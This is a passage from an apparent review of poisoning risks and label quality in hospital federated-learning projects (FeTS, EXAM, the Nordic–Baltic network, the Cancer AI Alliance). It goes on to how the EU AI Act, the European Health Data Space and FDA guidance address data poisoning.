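| Trimmed mean with noise | 0.651 | 0.119 |

Nayak emphasises that the combination's F1 score was about four times that of plain averaging. But the combination was less accurate than a model that put every record in the more common class, which would be about 70% accurate.

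The privacy was also weaker than it looks. Nayak's formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 9, but it lowers $\varepsilon$ on the assumption that one participant in 20 was chosen at random each round, when all 20 took part in every round. Without that reduction, the same formula gives about 186. Nayak did not run the trimmed mean with noise but without attackers, so we can't tell from the results how much of the damage came from the noise alone and how much from attackers who benefited from it.

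## What working hospital federations check and what the law requires

Hospitals that have trained models together have relied mainly on ethics approval, agreed labelling rules and personal trust. The organisers of FeTS and EXAM, two of the largest early federations, describe no cryptographic check on what a hospital trained on. The law does not require one either. The EU's AI Act and draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both name data poisoning as a risk. Under both, developers can choose measures that suit the risk and are expected to document their choices.

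### FeTS and the wrong labels at Site 48

The Federated Tumor Segmentation project (FeTS) trained a model to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans. Only about three people in 100,000 develop this tumour each year, so few hospitals see enough cases to train a good model alone. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) report in *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* that the project used data on 6,314 patients from 71 sites on six continents. Of these sites, 49 trained the model on their own computers and six only tested it. The other 16 had contributed to a public dataset of 231 cases, which the project treated as a single extra participant.

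The organisers put most of their effort into making the labels consistent. They gave every site the same software, which converted scans to a common format, aligned them and drew a first outline of the tumour. Neuroradiology experts then corrected the outline, following a written protocol that showed common errors. Each site set aside a fifth of its cases and tested the shared model on them in every round.

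The test used the Dice score, which measures how well two outlines overlap. If the model marks a region $A$ and the expert marks a region $B$, the score is

$$\frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

where the bars stand for the size of a region. If each region contains 100 points and they share 80, the score is 160/200 = 0.8. For the tumour core, the part that matters most to a surgeon, the average score started at 0.62 and rose by 33% during the project.

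Some sites had wrong labels despite the protocol. The organisers monitored the scores by hand, and during training they could find and correct only the errors that clearly lowered the overall score. They found subtler errors after training ended, including those at Site 48. The model's scores there differed sharply from the federation's average, and a small sample of scans the site shared contained wrong outlines.

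These errors did not noticeably harm the shared model. Pati and colleagues suspect this was because Site 48 had only 46 cases, less than 1% of the total, but they do not know how much better the model would have been without the errors. In a federation of four hospitals with equal numbers of cases, a hospital making the same errors would have had a weight of 25%.

Pati and colleagues also cite a study in which a model was trained on 641 glioblastoma cases. Twenty neuroradiologists, who didn't know who had drawn each outline, rated the model's outlines higher on average than those of experts who had labelled such scans. A model can apparently learn to ignore scattered mistakes in its training labels. This offers little protection when the mistakes are consistent, as when a technician marks one kind of tumour as healthy.

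A low score on a local test can come from wrong labels or from unusual patients, and somebody had to look at site 48's scans to tell which. The test also relies on each site to calculate its own score honestly, and, like SFPA's test, it can miss a backdoor.

Leaving out a doubtful site while someone checks its labels might barely reduce the model's performance in a federation this large. The number of cases more than doubled between an early stage and the final one, from 2,471 to 6,314, but the model did not perform significantly better on patients from outside the federation. Performance could fall much more in a smaller federation, as Malkani found when the largest hospital's unpoisoned data were missing.

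Encrypted connections protected the updates on their way to the University of Pennsylvania, where the aggregator ran inside a trusted execution environment. As in zkFL-Health, this environment protected the averaging but not the training at each site. The aggregator took an ordinary average, weighted by the number of cases. The organisers authenticated sites through personal contact.

Pati and colleagues list poisoned updates among the remaining threats but consider these protections sufficient for sites that trusted one another. For future federations, they recommend software that alerts a site when its score is unusually low. The software would run on the site's own computers to avoid leaking information.

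### EXAM and the limits of a local test

*Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth and Zhong, 2021) describes a federation of 20 institutions that trained EXAM, a model that used a chest X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results to predict how much oxygen an emergency patient would need 24 and 72 hours later. The organisers began recruiting institutions in March 2020 and released the model by the end of October. On the institutions' own test patients, the average AUC for the 24-hour prediction was 0.795 for locally trained models and 0.920 for the shared model.

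FeTS tried to make the data uniform, whereas EXAM's organisers instead set conditions for including a patient, such as a COVID-19 test and a chest X-ray taken in the emergency department. They left out reported symptoms and doctors' impressions, which vary more between hospitals than laboratory results do. If an institution had no values at all for a measurement, the software used the average from Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area hospital group.

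The labels recorded the oxygen treatment each patient received, on the assumption that it matched what the patient needed. But early in the pandemic, many hospitals gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution. Even accurate records could therefore have taught the model to overestimate how much oxygen patients needed, a problem that no proof could have exposed.

The institutions also had very unequal influence. The supplement to *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* lists between 24 and 2,994 cases per site. EXAM weighted updates by the amount of data, so the largest site had a weight of roughly 19% and the smallest about 0.15%. The three largest sites together held 53% of the cases. If the federation had switched to a case-weighted median, those three sites acting together could have decided every parameter.

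Some sites could not run a meaningful local test. *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (Flores, Dayan and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, left two sites out of the 24-hour comparison. One had recorded only 72-hour outcomes, and the other had only patients who breathed room air. An AUC can't be calculated without patients from both outcome groups. A federation that relies on local scores to find bad labels can't use them at sites like these.

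The aggregator also chose the best version of the model by averaging the scores the sites reported. A dishonest site could therefore have influenced which version the others received, even without poisoning an update.

Three hospitals that had not taken part in training provided a better test. At the largest, EXAM identified 95% of the patients who would need a ventilator or die within 24 hours, and it correctly ruled out these outcomes for 88% of the others. However, the three hospitals shared an ethics board with five of the training hospitals, so they were not wholly independent.

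Dayan and colleagues report no site with faulty labels like those at Site 48, but they had too little access to the data to work out why the model failed at most sites, so similar errors could have gone unnoticed. Ethics boards had approved or exempted the work at each institution, and encrypted connections protected the updates. The researchers also found that the model performed about as well when sites sent only the largest 25% of their changes. Sending fewer changes may reveal less about patients, but it does not show that a site trained honestly.

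### Federations at work in 2025 and 2026

More recent organisers have also focused on agreements between institutions. *Federated learning's uncomfortable truth* (Peltonen and Chomutare, 2026) describes a Nordic–Baltic network that ran from 2022 to 2025. It brought together nine institutions from Finland, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Estonia to train language models on patients' notes. The models were meant to find medical implants and harmful reactions to drugs.

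The network spent months writing a code of conduct and a common model for working together, because the institutions wanted to settle who would bear which risks. Configuring firewalls alone took weeks. In workshops before the project, the organisers found that doctors, lawyers and computer scientists disagreed on what "data quality" meant. This disagreement could put conflicting labels into a model without anyone intending harm.

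Peltonen and Chomutare argue that federations should spend most of their budget on coordination and governance. Every institution needs staff who can run the software and find faults in it, and each model update needs a security review. Cryptographic proofs would add to this work, because every hospital would have to produce them and somebody would have to investigate each failure.

The commentary discusses attacks on privacy but mentions neither poisoning nor a cryptographic check on participants. It is not a technical specification, so the network may have had protections that the commentary left out.

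A larger American project, the Cancer AI Alliance, connects Fred Hutch, Dana-Farber, Memorial Sloan Kettering and Johns Hopkins. According to GeekWire's *Cancer AI Alliance says new tech platform will speed breakthroughs*, each centre trains models on de-identified records behind its own firewall and shares only summaries of what the models learned. Dana-Farber says the centres and their technology partners agreed on a single technical, legal and governance structure. Memorial Sloan Kettering reports funding of $40 million.

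The alliance was still testing the platform in March 2026. Fred Hutch (2026) reported that researchers could use it under protocols that ethics boards had approved, and that one researcher hoped to have a model running within months. Announcements and news reports like these can show that the centres have a legal agreement and ethical oversight. They are not a reliable source of technical detail, so it remains unclear whether the alliance also checks updates cryptographically.

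In Canada, a network for hospitals and research institutes was still under development in October 2026. Digital Health & Discovery Platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* gives the example of a researcher in Vancouver who wants to study breast cancer records in Montreal and Toronto. The researcher logs in to a central hub, sees which data exist and then asks each hospital for approval. The European cancer-imaging federation EUCAIM also has a central hub, and its users log in through a shared identity service, according to EUCAIM's *Glossary*. These logins control who may use the records but do not establish whether the records are true.

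*Linking health data with trust* (2026), from the European heart-disease project CVDLINK, gives more detail about the project's cryptography. It lists differential privacy, multiparty computation and encrypted connections, all of which protect patients' privacy, but no check on participants. Its claim that model updates "carry no personal information" is too strong, because Raggio and colleagues could often tell from an unprotected update whether a hospital had trained on a particular patient's scans.

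### How much of the research uses real hospitals

Most published studies of federated learning in health care never connect separate hospitals. Researchers usually take one dataset, divide it into parts and treat each part as a hospital. Santos and Keane (2026), in *Federated Learning Authenticity Standard for Healthcare*, propose a six-level scale to make the difference clear:

- **Level 0** has no federation, only a model trained at one institution.
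- **Level 1** divides one dataset into artificial hospitals.
- **Level 2** uses data from several hospitals but gathers them in one place before dividing them again.
- **Level 3** is the first real federation. Hospitals keep their own records and train together, with much of the work done by hand.
- **Level 4** adds standard data formats and more automation.
- **Level 5** trains continuously inside live clinical systems.

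On this scale, Tertulino and colleagues' MIMIC-IV study is at Level 1 and FeTS is at Level 3. At Levels 1 and 2, researchers plant the false labels themselves, so they can count how many a defence caught. In a real federation, nobody has a list of the false labels, so if a defence finds none, there may be none or it may have missed them.

Four reviews give figures for how much research goes beyond simulation. Peltonen and Chomutare cite the largest, by Teo and colleagues (2024). The others, all from 2026, are *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction* and *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics*.

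| Review | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues | Real clinical applications | 5.2% of 612 studies |
| Cancer imaging | Training across separate institutions | 6 of 68 studies (8.8%) |
| Cardiovascular disease | Real data from several sites | 9 of 22 studies (41%) |
| Ethics | Clinical deployment | 13% of studies |

The cardiovascular figure is probably higher partly because its definition is looser. A study can use real data from several hospitals but gather them on one computer, which would put it at Level 2. Conversely, in a project described in the cancer-imaging review, three German university hospitals trained together over a real network but used existing research collections of breast and bowel cancer images. The project therefore tested the network and software more than the reliability of a hospital's own labels.

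FeTS, EXAM and the Nordic–Baltic network report no deliberate attacks. This is weak evidence that attacks are rare, because they don't describe any check designed to find one. Bad labels at Site 48 lasted until training was over, although nobody had tried to hide them. A careful attacker would be harder to notice, and a hospital that discovered an attack might prefer not to publish it.

### The EU AI Act: measures that suit the risk

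Article 15 of the EU's 2024 AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems. It requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that try to manipulate training data. Like researchers, the Act calls these attacks data poisoning, but it uses "model poisoning" to mean tampering with pre-trained components that a developer builds on. A crafted update from a hospital does not clearly fit either description, but a developer who ignored such updates would find it hard to argue that the system was secure.

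The duty falls on the provider, the organisation or person (such as a company or hospital) that develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that only sends updates to someone else's model is not automatically a provider. The provider therefore needs a contract that obliges participating hospitals to follow the labelling rules, report errors and allow audits. Hospitals that use the finished system have separate duties, such as following its instructions and monitoring how it performs.

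In health care, the Act's high-risk category mainly covers AI in medical devices that an outside body has to assess before sale, and it separately includes systems for the triage of emergency patients. CVDLINK describes health-related AI in general as high-risk, which is too broad. EXAM was meant to help with triage, so a product based on it would probably be high-risk. The Act largely exempts research and development before a system reaches the market, which would cover projects like FeTS and EXAM as long as they remained research.

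Under the Act as adopted, these duties would apply to the uses it lists separately, including emergency triage, from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest and the second to August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the amended text before relying on the original dates.

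Article 15 requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so a provider has to explain why its measures are adequate. It does not require a cryptographic proof. For four hospitals that know one another, a contract, a robust aggregation rule and regular audits of patients' charts might be enough. The same approach would be harder to justify for a system that accepts updates from thousands of wristbands, because nobody can audit each wearer. Range proofs or attested training could help there, but the provider would still have to deal with false data.

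Honest mistakes come under Article 10, which requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The labels at Site 48 would be a problem under this article even though no one attacked the model. The provider must also document where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them.

This duty is hard to fulfil in federated learning because the provider can't look at the records. It could ask each hospital to check a sample of its own labels, but Site 48 might have repeated its mistakes in the check. An outside audit of a committed dataset would provide better evidence, but the Act does not require one.

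### The European Health Data Space: control over access

The EU's European Health Data Space regulation came into force in March 2025. It gives researchers and companies a way to use health records that doctors collected for treatment. Most of the rules on this secondary use apply from March 2029. Applicants request a permit from a national authority called a health data access body, and hospitals that hold the relevant data must make them available.

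The permit holder can work with the records only in a secure processing environment. This is a computer system that limits access to authorised people, logs what they do and lets them take out only non-personal data. The access bodies must make sure that these environments meet the security requirements and undergo regular audits. Hospitals must supply and describe the data, and permit holders must keep to the terms of the permit.

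These safeguards make it harder to alter records inside the environment without leaving a trace, but they would leave in place a false label that a hospital had entered earlier. The regulation also creates a quality label for datasets, which is compulsory if public money paid for collecting the data. The quality label covers areas such as documentation, completeness and how the hospital manages quality. It can show users how carefully a hospital checks its records, but it does not prove that any particular diagnosis is right.

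The rule that only non-personal data may leave a secure environment could make federated learning difficult. Suppose three countries each train a model in their own secure environment and send an update to a shared aggregator after every round. Somebody would have to establish that each update was non-personal, and the membership test by Raggio and colleagues suggests that this can't be assumed. Secure aggregation would strengthen the case that the updates are non-personal, but it would also make them harder to screen for poisoning.

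The regulation does not require cryptographic proof from participants. It instructs the Commission to set detailed technical requirements for secure environments by March 2027, and these could be more specific about security. Peltonen and Chomutare fear that the data space will reinforce centralised data storage. They also complain that Europe has no legal framework for cross-border health data networks and that countries interpret the GDPR differently.

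Hospitals that agree to train on their own records may not need a permit under the new system. They must still comply with the GDPR, which requires security appropriate to the risk. The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure, which complicates keeping permanent logs.

### The FDA: evidence from the manufacturer

In the United States, the main duties fall on the manufacturer that asks the FDA to authorise a medical device. Hospitals that supply updates are involved mainly through their contracts with the manufacturer. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which gives data poisoning as an example of a cybersecurity threat to AI. It recommends that manufacturers keep test data separate from training data and explain how they collected and labelled their data and how well the data represent the intended patients.

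FDA guidance is not binding, even in final form, so a manufacturer can use another approach if that approach meets the underlying law. For a federated model, independent test data would probably be the most persuasive evidence, because the manufacturer could examine those records even though it could not see the training data. Testing on them could reveal that swapped labels had damaged the model, but it would miss the same kinds of problems that SFPA's reference cases miss.

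Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act imposes binding cybersecurity duties on manufacturers of devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Since 2023, these manufacturers have had to give the FDA a plan for dealing with vulnerabilities and a list of software components. They must also maintain processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. Section 524B does not require cryptographic proofs or specifically mention poisoned training data.

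If a federation continues training a model after the device goes on sale, each new version could need its own review. The FDA can authorise certain changes in advance under a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and what risks they carry. For a federated model, the plan could specify which hospitals may contribute, who audits their labels, and which test results would stop a new version from reaching patients.
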